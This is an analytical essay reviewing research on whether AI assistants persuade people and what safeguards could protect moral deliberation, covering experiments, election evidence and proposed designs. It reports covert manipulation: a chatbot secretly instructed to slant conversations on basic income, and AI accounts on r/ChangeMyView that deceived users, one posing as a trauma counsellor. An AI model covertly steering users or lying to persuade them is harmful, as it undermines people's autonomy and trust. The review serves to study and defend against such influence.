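In ordinary use, people talk to AI about recipes, work and travel far more often than about contested questions. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much a chatbot could persuade people under these conditions. They built their own chatbot, with web search and the other usual features, and invited registered voters from three American states to use it. After four weeks, when people had got used to it, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups:

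- For the *stealth* group, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against each person's view on universal basic income, a policy of regular payments to everyone. It could do this only where the subject fitted naturally, in a sentence or two, and at most once per conversation.
- The *control* group used the same chatbot without the instruction.
- The *open persuasion* group also used the ordinary chatbot. At the end of the eight weeks, they had one conversation with an AI that openly argued against their view.

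The researchers paid all participants to have at least ten conversations a week but let them choose the topics. Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved people by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, stealth persuasion would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point change could be due to chance.

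The stealth chatbot had few chances to persuade anyone. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had been in a conversation where it mentioned basic income. The researchers then gave all three groups an economic news story and suggested economic topics, but 40% of the stealth group still never encountered basic income.

The mentions also had little effect on the people who saw them. Being in the stealth group raised the chance of having at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its side by 51 percentage points. If those conversations produced the whole effect, it was about 0.034 / 0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations, for the people who had them. This is still only a fifth of the effect of open persuasion. The sentences about basic income totaled about 54 words in a typical stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

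The stealth group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did and was slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. A company that wanted a larger effect would have to make its chatbot push a view harder, and more users would notice the bias. The researchers add that a company could train a model to persuade, which they did not try, and that even a small effect could matter in a close election.

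This is good evidence that a few hidden sentences won't change what most people think. But the researchers' earlier pilot experiment on the same platform is closer to moral deliberation. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For some, it had a hidden instruction to stress the mental health benefits and not to volunteer any harms, while for the others it gave a balanced account. The slanted version moved people 0.17 standard deviations further towards a favourable view, about five times the effect of stealth persuasion in the main study.

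Both experiments hid the instruction, but in the pilot the conversation was already about the relevant subject. The same is true when someone asks an assistant to help them think about eating meat, so the assistant doesn't have to wait for an opening as the stealth chatbot did.

### Elections, propaganda and willing listeners

If AI were changing many minds outside experiments, there should be signs of it in politics. Tadepalli (2026) looked for them in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* and found almost none. In the American midterm elections of 2026, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads. Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending but lost heavily and did worse than the polls had predicted. In OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT, none of the five operations had attracted a substantial real audience.

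Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because the participants have agreed to pay attention to long messages and may not hold their views strongly. When one campaign used AI chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% replied. Between 10% and 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, or two or three of every thousand people contacted.

The best reply to the election evidence is that it mostly concerns ads made with AI, which people can't question or tell their doubts to. Republicans might also have lost by more without the ads, and we can't tell from the election results whether they would have. The text-message figures are better evidence because they are about conversations, and they support Tadepalli's view that most people don't want to talk politics with a campaign's chatbot.

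Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, likewise argues that getting people's attention is much harder than being persuasive. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning, a saving too small to transform politics.

This argument is convincing when applied to campaigns and propagandists, who have to interrupt people. It is much weaker for an assistant that people choose to consult, because the developer already has users' attention and the users have usually picked the topic.

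Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, describes a study in which Zurich researchers secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. The accounts were better at this than about 98% of the forum's users. They also lied, with one posing as a trauma counsellor. Linch considers the study arguably unethical but more realistic for that reason, since people who misuse AI persuasion won't follow research ethics either. Linch still gives more weight to the lack of visible effects in the world, and guesses that current AI is between an average person and an average professional at persuasion in general.

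Deliberating with an AI is one of the few settings that resemble r/ChangeMyView. People choose to have long conversations about a disputed question, may well do so repeatedly, and want to hear reasons that might change their minds. This is much more like the open conversation in the eight-week experiment than the stealth mentions. Knowing about the attempt to persuade them didn't protect participants in the open conversation either. They rated the AI as far more intent on persuading them than people who had an unrelated conversation did, but still changed their minds.

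*The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found that spoken conversations with a model shifted people's opinions even when the researchers hadn't told it to take a side.

Such conversations are still fairly uncommon. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic in which about 6% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026 touched on politics, public policy or social issues. But an AI-assisted long reflection would make conversations about values common, so their rarity today is little evidence of how people would fare during it.

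### Decisions made before the effect fades

The fading of persuasive effects protects people only if they delay their decisions until the effects have faded. In the social media experiment, the difference between the groups was 0.17 standard deviations at first, 0.10 three weeks later and 0.03 after about nine weeks. Forethought's essay on viatopia describes a hypothetical month-long meeting of delegates to write a constitution for a world with advanced AI. If persuasion faded at a similar pace there, a slanted assistant that delegates talked with in the second week would still have roughly 60% to 70% of its initial effect on them when they voted at the end of the month.

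Imagine that 45% of people support some irreversible step, such as sending out the first ships to settle other star systems. They discuss it with an assistant that favours the step, and support rises by 21 points, as in the basic income experiment. If a seventh of that change is left ten months later, as in the follow-up on British policies, support develops like this:

| When people vote | Support | Result |
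|---|---|---|
| Before the conversations | 45% | Against |
| Straight afterwards | 66% | In favour |
| Ten months later | 48% | Against |

The ships would already have left by the time most people went back to opposing sending them. In a reflection lasting centuries, a change of mind that wears off within a year would hardly affect the outcome. Compressing the reflection removes this protection, unless the process includes waiting periods, which would slow it down.

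However, the later opinion isn't necessarily the better one. People forget good reasons as well as bad ones, and they may be best informed just after discussing a question. Juries decide right after hearing the evidence for much the same reason. If the assistant was honest and well informed, the vote at 66% might be the wise one, and waiting would only let people return to an old mistake.

Even then, fading would be a problem for those who hope AI can speed up moral progress. Ord wanted reflection to end in a lasting consensus. If most of a change disappears within ten months, people would need repeated reminders of the arguments, or would have to live under decisions they no longer agreed with.

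### Whether repeated conversations add up

People who return to an assistant regularly may not give its influence time to fade. In the earlier model of shrinking variety, each conversation moved a person a fraction *a* of the way towards the AI's view, and nothing faded in between. Suppose instead that only a fraction *r* of the person's total shift remains when the next conversation begins. After many conversations, their view just after each one settles at

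*a* / (1 − *r*(1 − *a*))

of the distance from their original view to the AI's.

The table shows the result if *a* is 0.1 and opinions fade steadily at the rate seen in the first three weeks after the social media experiment.

| How often they talk | Shift remaining at the next conversation | Final distance towards the AI's view |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 97% | 81% |
| Weekly | 84% | 40% |
| Monthly | 46% | 17% |

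Even if the effects fade at the same rate, monthly conversations could be fairly harmless while daily ones are very influential. But this assumes that the hundredth conversation is as persuasive as the first. People may stop responding to arguments they have already heard, or learn to answer them. They might also come to trust the assistant more, which would make later conversations more persuasive.

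Nobody seems to have tested whether the effects accumulate with long, open conversations, and Hackenburg and colleagues name this as a subject for future research. The eight-week experiment found no sign that they do. The stealth effect didn't clearly grow from week to week, and people whose usual topics gave the chatbot more openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations but didn't change their minds more. This counts against a simple build-up, but each attempt at persuasion was only a sentence or two long.

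*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) collected more suitable conversations. In it, 770 Italian adults each discussed one topic with one model once a week for four weeks, with ten exchanges per session, and reported after each session how much their opinion had changed. The published data could show whether later conversations change people less than earlier ones. But everyone discussed one of the three main topics (climate change, anxiety about mathematics and health misinformation), so there is no control group to separate the model's influence from changes that would have happened anyway. None of these topics is mainly a moral question.

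A month of AI help may also weaken people's own judgement, even if no particular belief lasts. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, asked 67 people to judge whether news items were real or fake, first with help from a persuasive AI and then alone on new items. While they used the AI, their accuracy improved by 21% on average. By the fourth week, their accuracy without it was 15.3% lower than at the start. All the participants used the AI, so boredom or harder items could explain some of the decline. If the result holds up and applies to moral questions, people could return to their old opinions after each conversation and still become less able to judge the next argument by themselves.

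## Safeguards within the conversation

Developers could change how an assistant talks so that its users do more of the thinking. The assistant could say less, ask questions, argue the other side or make people wait. Most of these changes block only one kind of influence, and researchers have tested few of them on moral questions.

### Asking questions instead of giving verdicts

An assistant that only asks questions gives people no verdict to defer to. It also makes them practise moral reasoning, which should reduce the risk of moral deskilling. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara and Deckers (2019) proposed such an assistant several years before ChatGPT. They rejected machines that make moral decisions for people. They also rejected advisers that take someone's values as given and work out what to do, because the person would learn little and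 would rarely question those values. In their own design, the user answers first and has the final word. In between, the assistant has six jobs:

- check the facts behind the user's judgement
- point out words that have more than one meaning
- look for contradictions and faulty logic
- compare the judgement with the main positions in ethics and with common opinion
- warn users who are too tired, hungry or distracted to decide well
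- suggest how to carry out the decision

The virtual assistant's questions would include "Is this your last reason?" and "What do you mean with this word?". Lara's *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2021) expanded the design into "SocrAI", a chatbot based on continuous questioning.

An assistant that asks questions still needs some view of which questions are worth asking. Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, point out that comparing a user's views with ethical theory and common opinion brings in moral content, even though the assistant would present it neutrally. In Aristotle's Athens, it would have warned opponents of slavery that few people shared their view. Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, object that Lara and Deckers never specify how the assistant should reason. Galatolo's team tested open models in this role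 and found persistent weaknesses, particularly in abductive reasoning, which works back from a case to the explanation that fits it best. Newer models are probably better at it.

Lara and Deckers also expected their assistant to influence people more than human advisers do. They thought people would trust it because it lacked human failings, and they suggested matching its language to each user's personality and mood to increase that trust. They saw this as an advantage because good arguments would then change more behaviour. But the same trust would make an assistant that asked slanted questions more dangerous than a slanted adviser, because users would be less likely to notice its slant.

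Questions can also contain advice. In *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, Landes and colleagues give the example "are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" Their more open version asks why someone might choose the pizza over the steak. Even this question prompts reasons for only one side, and people who come up with reasons for a position may persuade themselves of it.

There is little direct evidence on whether questioning protects people. The chatbot that Teng and colleagues used to shift moral ratings ended every reply with an open question. Their control chatbot did too, but it talked about other subjects and didn't shift the ratings. The questions therefore probably didn't cause the shift, but they didn't prevent it either. More encouragingly, believers in conspiracy theories became less convinced after a chatbot prompted them to reflect on the uncertainties in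 their belief. The same happened when they reflected without a chatbot, so the reflection itself may explain most of the effect.

A better test would give people the same moral question and randomly assign them an adviser or a questioner. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) uses a similar design for students revising essays, comparing a structured Socratic chatbot with an ordinary tutoring one. It introduces both as "the chatbot" so that students don't expect more from one than the other. For moral questions, researchers should also give the questioners different leanings and see whether people end up agreeing with the one they talked to.

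### Advisers built on the person's own values

A personalized adviser is meant to keep the developer's values out of its advice by starting from the user's. In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, Lang (2025) imagines an adviser with two models of its user, one of the person as they are and one of the person they want to become. Its advice is meant to help the user become that person.

Suppose a lapsed vegetarian, whose ideal self eats no meat, asks an adviser whether to accept a meat dish from a generous host. The adviser recommends declining, and the user replies that they don't hold those values. The adviser may have misunderstood the user from the start. Or the user may have changed their values, or may just want the meat and be making excuses, and these two can sound almost the same in a conversation.

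Lang calls this the Anchoring Problem. An adviser that "drops anchor" and holds users to their earlier values hinders moral growth, while one that "chases the horizon" and accepts whatever they now say gives in to every temptation and whim. An adviser could avoid both faults by aiming at better values, but then somebody has to choose which values are better, a choice personalization was meant to avoid. Galatolo and colleagues add that an adviser limited to the user's own principles may become an echo chamber, and that excluding even the worst principles means taking a moral position.

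Lang's solution is "co-reasoning". The adviser asks the user about the apparent change, and both must give reasons. It requires more justification when a change is sudden, large and poorly explained, and does not update its models if the cause remains unclear. By default, it supports the values the user has endorsed after deliberation.

These rules would make it harder to talk someone out of their values quickly, but they also favour whatever people already believe. Lang mentions Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing it is wrong. An adviser that supported Huck's considered values would have asked him to justify helping Jim, and he couldn't have. Lang says that users must be able to challenge the default, but someone in Huck's position might not know how.

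People may also believe what the adviser tells them about themselves. If it tells someone that they are a vegetarian at heart, they may become one. Lang replies that friends and advertisers influence people's values too, and that a cautious adviser could keep to factual claims in fairly neutral wording. Lang also expects many personalized advisers to be less dangerous than one central system, but that depends on how much the advisers differ. If they all run on the same model, they may apply the same standard for what counts as a genuine change of values to millions of people.

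Some evidence suggests that people want more than agreement from an adviser. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants who read advice on dilemmas favoured an adviser that reasoned from their values but recommended a different decision. The study measured which adviser they chose, not whether they reconsidered. A manipulator could exploit this preference by presenting a conclusion as what the user's own values require, though a similar tactic, moral reframing, worked poorly in the British experiments.

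### CONSIDER and the case for an opponent

CONSIDER is a prototype that argues against its users on purpose. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues designed it for "radical moral disagreements", such as those over abortion, immigration and war, where people's positions are part of their identity and there may be no middle ground. Many people avoid discussing these subjects because they could lose friends or damage their reputation.

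The design draws on John Stuart Mill's reasons for listening to opponents. The opposing view may be right, or it may contain part of the truth. Even if it is completely wrong, answering it helps people understand their own view instead of holding it out of habit. None of these benefits requires anyone to change sides, so CONSIDER aims to clarify people's values. It works in five stages:

1. The user chooses a topic and narrows it to something concrete, such as whether a particular action in a war was justified.
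2. An AI agent asks what they believe, why, and how strongly. It writes a summary, which they confirm or correct.
3. A second agent uses the summary to write a profile of a realistic opponent, including core values and commitments that the opponent won't give up.
4. A third agent argues from that profile. It also asks questions and tries to find out whether the disagreement is about facts or values.
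5. Other models analyse the conversation. They show the user where the two sides agreed, how far the user acknowledged uncertainty, and which moral considerations featured most.

The written profile in the third stage is a sensible protection against sycophancy, because an opponent the AI improvised might gradually adopt the user's wording and stop disagreeing. But the profile describes only one of many possible opponents. Someone who thinks eating meat is wrong might learn very different things from debating a farmer worried about rural jobs than from debating a philosopher who thinks it is good to create happy animals.

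Hohnen-Ford and colleagues have not yet run a user study. Sixteen experts tried CONSIDER in February 2026, and their seminar produced a list of seven risks:

| Risk | What could happen | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | People prefer arguing with AI to arguing with each other | Present the tool as preparation for real conversations |
| Belief offloading | The AI becomes part of how people form and keep their moral beliefs | Ask users to confirm or correct its summary |
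| Homogeneity of values | The opposing views come from a narrow range | Test for bias, and train on feedback from more varied people |
| Techno-solutionism | People treat a social problem as a technical one | No specific response |
| Entrenchment | Hearing the other side hardens people's views | Study it in future research |
| Playing to win | Users try to beat the AI instead of understanding it | Instruct the AI to aim for understanding |
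| Psychological harm | A challenge to someone's identity distresses them | Detect distress and make the challenge gentler |

The prototype also can't search for evidence. It is instructed to be curious about users' factual claims without necessarily disputing them, which keeps the conversation friendly but may leave a false claim uncorrected.

Related experiments offer some evidence on entrenchment. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), people who heard counterarguments from an AI partner softened their position and viewed their opponents more favorably, although the gap between their feelings toward the two sides widened again between sessions. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 83 people discussed a topic with one of three chatbots. The one that always disagreed changed the opinions of 59% of its users, compared with 31% for a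 balanced one and 33% for one that reinforced users' views. The groups were so small that the difference between the opposing and reinforcing chatbots could be due to chance.

These results suggest that widespread entrenchment is less likely, but also that an opponent persuades people, which is awkward for a tool meant to clarify values. If people on both sides used it and moved towards the opposing view, opinions would become less varied without anyone intending it.

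An AI that argues against people may not improve their reasoning either. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025) added AI teammates to group discussions of moral questions and scored how well people supported or qualified their claims. Groups without AI scored 0.76 on average. Groups with a contrarian AI teammate scored 0.77, which was no clear improvement, while groups with a supportive one scored 0.86.

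### Two advocates or a list of options

When each side has its own advocate, neither advocate can slant the whole selection of arguments. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested this on factual claims. One copy of GPT-4o argued that a claim was true and another argued that it was false, while a human judge questioned them over three rounds. Other judges questioned a single AI consultant. Debate helped people assess the claims. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also found that debate helped human judges, but weaker AI models did not correct themselves in the same way. This is a reason not to save time by having such models judge moral debates for people.

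Two advocates arguing opposite sides can mislead people about how balanced a question is. In the earlier example with 200 arguments, a quarter supported a claim and the rest opposed it. If each advocate presents five arguments, the person hears an even split. This may still be fair if the supporting arguments are stronger, but the person can't tell whether they are from ten arguments.

A debate also needs exactly two positions. If one advocate defends eating meat and the other wants people to stop, neither has much reason to mention eating less of it. An assistant could list several options instead, but then it decides what belongs on the list. Consulting several AI advisers would produce more options, but it may create pressure to conform if most of them agree. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) examines this problem.

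### Making people think before the answer

Designers sometimes add friction, a deliberate obstacle that makes people stop and think. The best-studied kind is the *cognitive forcing function*, which is meant to stop people from accepting the AI's answers automatically. It might hide the AI's recommendation until someone has committed to their own answer.

According to the research summarized in *AI Watchdog* (2026), forcing functions reduce overreliance more dependably than explanations do, at least in single decisions. Across five studies with 731 people, explanations helped only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. They may therefore help less with moral advice, because checking whether a moral argument is sound can take as much work as answering the question. Forcing functions can also fail. In a study of 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients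 would become violent, three of them did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't much enjoy thinking hard. *AI Watchdog* found no tests of forcing functions against manipulation over a whole conversation.

Committing to an answer first seems to be a weak defence against moral persuasion. In the conspiracy experiments and two of the laptop dilemma experiments, people stated their view first and still changed it. Forcing functions may work better against advice that people accept without thinking than against advice that gives them something new to think about.

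Friction can also waste users' time without making them think more. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) separates the effect of engaging from the effect of waiting by comparing "Engage-to-Unlock", which provides AI help only after users have engaged with the task, with a version that makes them wait about as long whether or not they engage. If both worked equally well, a timer would be enough. The paper notes that forcing functions like these often make a system less pleasant to use, so a company that added one might lose users to a competitor that didn't.

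Enríquez and colleagues suggest that AI should make it easier to get information but shouldn't try to speed up deliberation itself, because understanding other people's views and revising one's own takes time. If they are right, good safeguards would limit how much AI can speed up moral reflection. They also warn that people may prefer validation to challenge, which would make it hard to get them to accept such safeguards.

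### Slower and shorter replies

Slower, shorter replies would give people more time to think of objections and less text to read. An AI limited to roughly the pace and length of human debaters lost its advantage over them, though it kept most of its persuasive effect. This is the clearest evidence that changing an assistant's manner can make it less persuasive.

The drawback is that people hear fewer facts, about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 in that experiment. If one of 40 relevant facts would change someone's mind for a good reason, an assistant that mentions 37 of them at random has a 93% chance of including it, while one that mentions 12 has a 30% chance. *Just the facts* suggests that an assistant that held back facts would also do less to correct false beliefs. An instruction to be accurate has less of this drawback, because it mainly removes claims that people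 are better off without.

If pace matters independently of length, developers could present the same information more slowly, for instance by giving all 37 facts as a written list and discussing them one at a time.

### Labels

A label saying that AI wrote a text is easy to add and lets readers be more careful, but it doesn't seem to make the text less persuasive. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) gave people messages about policies that were labelled as AI-written, labelled as human-written, or unlabelled. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 points on average. Among people who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far people changed their minds, how accurate they judged the message to be, or whether they intended to share it.

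The labels therefore failed for some reason other than people ignoring or doubting them, possibly because they gave no information about whether the arguments were good or whether someone had slanted them. More specific warnings did no better in the experiments with biased writing assistants.

Labels add even less in a conversation with an assistant, since users normally know it is an AI. Reminding them might make them argue back less, as Tomaino's participants did. Labels are still useful for other purposes, such as finding out how much of a public debate AI has written.

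### One question, two conversations

Suppose someone gave up meat a year ago and asks an assistant whether it is wrong to keep eating free-range eggs. An assistant acting as an adviser might answer that it probably is. It explains that free-range hens live better than caged ones, but the hatcheries that supply both usually kill male chicks soon after they hatch, because they will never lay eggs. Farms also slaughter most hens after a year or two. The person then asks about eggs from a neighbour who keeps a few hens. The adviser replies that those are easier to defend, especially if the neighbour keeps the hens once they stop laying, and recommends buying them.

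This takes two minutes. The person now knows about the chicks and could repeat the argument to a friend, but may have accepted the verdict without weighing it. The adviser also didn't mention that eggs are a cheap source of protein, or discuss whether one shopper's choice makes any difference to a hatchery.

An AI questioner might start by asking a person why they gave up meat. They reply that they don't want animals to die for their meals. It asks whether any animal dies for an egg, and they say no, because hens lay eggs anyway. It asks whether free-range hens have good lives, and they think so. Finally, it asks whether they could defend their choice to a vegan friend, and they work out what they would say. After ten minutes, they decide that free-range eggs are fine. They have reached this conclusion in their own words and from their own values, but it rests on the mistaken belief that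 no animal dies for an egg. They still don't know that hatcheries supplying egg farms usually kill the male chicks.

An assistant discussing whether it is wrong to eat eggs could ask, "Do you know what happens to the male chicks?" Lara and Deckers would want it to ask this, since their assistant has to check the facts. But the question draws the person's attention to the chicks, and most people would guess which answer the assistant favours. If the assistant instead asked how the person's grandmother would feel if they refused her cakes, they might become more confident that eating eggs is fine. Both questions are reasonable, and the person doesn't know which others the assistant could have asked.

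The assistant might do better to state that hatcheries usually kill male chicks and that free-range hens live better than caged ones, and then ask what the person thinks. It would still be choosing the facts, but the person could check both in a few minutes and would have to reach a moral conclusion alone.

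## Safeguards for a whole process of deliberation

Someone who asks one assistant about the ethics of eating eggs can't tell what another assistant would have asked them. In a large deliberation, the organizers can compare the conclusions of many people who used different assistants. They can also compare those conclusions with the results of human discussion and with what the same people think months later. These comparisons take time, so they reduce how much AI speeds up the deliberation.

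### Comparing AI's influence with deliberative polls

In a deliberative poll, citizens discuss balanced material in small groups and question competing experts, and researchers survey them before and after. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method at Stanford in the 1980s, and organizers have since used it over 150 times. Hewitt and colleagues built DeliberationBench on the idea that AI's influence is less worrying if it moves people in the same direction as a deliberative poll does. People who disagree about a policy could still accept this standard if they agree that the poll is a fair way to change minds.

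The benchmark uses 65 proposals from four American polls conducted between 2019 and 2023, with 2,460 participants in total. Half of its 12 topics concern taxes, benefits, energy and voting, and the other half concern how chatbots should behave. The 4,088 Americans who talked with one of the six models rated the proposals on one topic before and after the conversation. About three quarters discussed that topic, for ten minutes on average, and the rest discussed travel. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone. In conversations about policy, they told the models only to keep their name and maker secret.

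| | US political proposals | Proposals about chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of a person's change (0 to 10 scale) | 0.94 | 1.30 |
| People who said the conversation changed their views | 44.0% | 43.8% |
| Match with the polls (p-value) | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Match among people who discussed travel (p-value) | 0.46 | 0.26 |

The first row counts movement in either direction, so it does not measure a persuasive effect. If half the participants moved up a point and half moved down one, the figure would be 1.0 even though the average opinion hadn't changed. The figure also includes ordinary drift in opinion. Hewitt and colleagues describe the models' influence as modest compared with that of models instructed to persuade.

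They measured the match by comparing the average change on each proposal with the change in the original poll. A p-value is the probability of a match at least that close if the two sets of changes were unrelated. The small p-values for people who discussed the proposals make chance an unlikely explanation, but they don't directly show how close the match was. With about thirty proposals in each set, p-values this small usually require a correlation of roughly 0.4 or more. At 0.4, the poll results would account for only about 16% of the variation in the AI results. The true link may be closer, since random error in both sets of results weakens the measured correlation. The match also held within each political party and among people who started with different opinions.

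Participants rated some models as much more accurate, compelling and enjoyable than others, with GPT-5 near the bottom, but the models did not clearly differ in how much they influenced opinions. User ratings would therefore be a poor way to monitor influence.

### What a match with a poll leaves open

Two groups can change their views in the same direction for different reasons. Suppose support for new nuclear plants rises by one point in a poll because people questioned engineers about safety, and by one point after AI conversations because people heard from the model that most experts were in favour. The benchmark would treat these results as the same, although the first group did much more of its own thinking. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, accept that a model could move people the "right" way with faulty or one-sided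 arguments. They recommend also testing whether models make people's factual beliefs more accurate and present different viewpoints fairly.

The models may also have learned from published reports about these polls, or from the same experts' arguments, so some of the match could come from shared sources rather than a similar process.

A mismatch isn't always bad either. A model might move people the opposite way from the poll by telling them something important that the poll's briefing material left out, so Hewitt and colleagues don't want developers to train models to match the polls. They would treat a correlation near zero, or a negative one, as a warning that calls for a closer look. Even this use of the polls assumes that another random sample of citizens would have changed its mind in much the same way.

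The standard is hardest to apply to moral questions. Some of the proposals, such as free college tuition for students who can't afford it, have a moral side, but none is about what is ultimately worth valuing. Organizers could hold polls on such questions. The results would show what a few hundred people today think after a short discussion, whereas a long reflection is supposed to find mistakes that nearly everyone shares.

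Rapid change would also make the polls go out of date sooner. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed within a few years. If AI packed a century of change into a decade, a poll that now stays current for five years might stay current for six months. Kroner Dale and colleagues plan to test new models quickly by simulating users, and to run an experiment with people only when the simulation gives an unusual result. But if the simulated users are models too, they may share the assistant's blind spots.

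### Assigning people to assistants that disagree

Organizers can test authorship more directly, without a poll, by randomly assigning people to assistants that have the same arguments but different leanings and measuring how far the groups' conclusions differ. This adapts the experiment proposed earlier for telling whether people agree because they share reasons or because they used the same model.

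Suppose 600 people, in three groups of 200, deliberate about whether humanity should send out its first ships to settle other star systems. There are two AI assistants. On a scale from 0 (against sending the ships) to 100 (in favour), one assistant's view is 70 and the other's is 30. These numbers are invented.

| Group | Average before | Average after | Would vote to send the ships |
|---|---|---|---|
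| Assistant leaning towards 70 | 50 | 62 | 61% |
| Assistant leaning towards 30 | 50 | 52 | 48% |
| No AI | 50 | 57 | 55% |

The two groups with assistants end up 10 points apart. Dividing this by the 40-point gap between the assistants gives 0.25, so a quarter of the assistants' disagreement has passed to their users. A result of 0 would mean the choice of assistant made no difference, and 1 would mean users ended up as far apart as the assistants. Here the choice of assistant also decides the vote, so the organizers shouldn't treat the question as settled, even though the group without AI has a majority.

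If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25, these group sizes give a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 15 for the 10-point difference. The organizers would need about 2,450 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of only 2 points. A small deliberation could therefore appear to pass this test because it had too few people to detect a real difference.

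A low score can also mislead if both assistants omit the same important argument, because comparing them can't reveal the omission. A high score doesn't prove manipulation, since one assistant might have found a better argument in the shared collection. But it does show that people's conclusions depended on something they would not have chosen for themselves, and the organizers can look for the arguments that made the difference.

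Several experiments resemble this test. Undecided people ended up 25.7 points apart after GPT-4o argued for or against a conspiracy theory. If the two versions of GPT-4o count as leaning towards 100 and 0, the score is about 0.26. In the first laptop dilemma experiment, opposing advice produced a difference of about 13 points on a 100-point scale, for a score of about 0.13. The two versions of GPT-4o that argued from different moral theories left their users almost a standard deviation apart on measures of moral leaning. A deliberation would therefore probably fail the test if its assistants pushed in opposite directions. The result is less clear for assistants that lean only slightly and aren't trying to persuade anyone.

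Organizers can't just ask people whether their assistant was biased. Enríquez and colleagues describe experiments with chatbots that were equally biased in opposite directions. People thought only the chatbot that disagreed with them was biased.

The test adds little time because the groups can work in parallel. But it gives many people a slanted assistant for a decision that matters, so organizers should tell everyone beforehand that the assistants are slanted. Warnings did little to protect people from biased writing assistants, so this warning probably wouldn't spoil the test. Afterwards, people could talk with an assistant with the opposite slant before they vote. That would double their conversation time, which might add an hour or a month.

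### Using several models and keeping some people without AI

Giving people several assistants protects them only as far as the assistants make different mistakes. Suppose *k* models each estimate the answer to a question, and the correlation between any two models' errors is *ρ*. Their average is then as reliable as the average of

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent models. If *ρ* is 0.5, five models are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred are worth just under 2. Adding a sixth similar assistant is almost useless, while reducing the correlation to 0.1 would make the original five worth about 3.6.

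To make the assistants' answers less correlated, developers would probably have to use different training texts, human raters and ideas of what a good answer is. Even then, the models would be trained on much of the same human writing. Building a model this way could take many months, though organizers would need to do it only once for many questions. People who read every assistant's answer spend several times as long on each question. Assigning different assistants to different people avoids the extra reading, but then people have to meet and compare what they heard.

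A group that deliberates without AI could reveal errors that all the assistants share. DeliberationBench didn't include one, since its control group also talked with a model. If this group reached a different conclusion from the AI users, the organizers would know where to look for errors. The difference wouldn't prove that the assistants had misled their users, since the assistants might have explained something that the group missed. The group would also keep practising moral judgement without help, a skill that AI users might lose.

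Keeping such a group free of AI is hard. Its members would need briefing material that no model had written or selected, and probably a supervised place to meet. Enríquez and colleagues call meeting in person the gold standard for high-quality deliberation, though it can't include whole populations. They also note that well-designed online forums supported productive discussion at a modest scale without AI.

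Having a group work through the same questions without AI could slow the process more than any other safeguard. If AI lets people do a century of moral thinking in a year, this group will have barely started when the others finish. Waiting for it to catch up would lose all the speed gained from AI. A compromise is to give the group a random sample of the questions, plus any on which an irreversible decision depends. It might check 5 questions out of 100, and the organizers would have to assume that the AI assistants behaved similarly on the other 95. That assumption is weakest for questions unlike any in the sample.

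### Waiting, keeping records and making decisions reversible

Because persuasive effects often fade, organizers can ask people the same question again later. They might hold one vote just after the deliberation and another three months later, with no AI conversations on the subject in between, and act only if both votes agree. This protects best against a conclusion that depended on a single vivid conversation, and less well against an assistant that people use every day for other purposes, since it could keep influencing their wider outlook.

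A three-month wait on each of 20 questions adds five years if people take the questions one at a time, but only three months if all the waits overlap. But moral questions often depend on each other. People can't settle how many new worlds to fill with happy people until they have decided whether creating extra happy people is good. Four questions that each depend on the one before would need at least a year of waiting, however fast the AI was.

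People could reread their notes before the second vote so that they don't forget good reasons in the meantime, provided that they, not the assistant, wrote the notes.

Better still, people could record what they think of each reason as well as what they conclude. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) reproduces a survey form for this. Participants rate their agreement with a list of considerations and rank a list of options, both before and after a discussion. That study gave the form to AI agents, but people could fill it in too. For a debate about meat, the considerations might include "pigs suffer severely on most farms" and "family traditions are worth preserving", and the options might be to ban factory farms, label their products or leave the farms alone.

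If someone's ranking changes a lot while their ratings of the considerations stay the same, they may have deferred to the assistant. They may also have given an old consideration more weight, or changed their mind for a reason that the list left out, so organizers should follow up before drawing conclusions. Organizers can also compare participants, since two people who agree on nearly every consideration but rank the options in opposite orders are probably responding to something the form doesn't cover.

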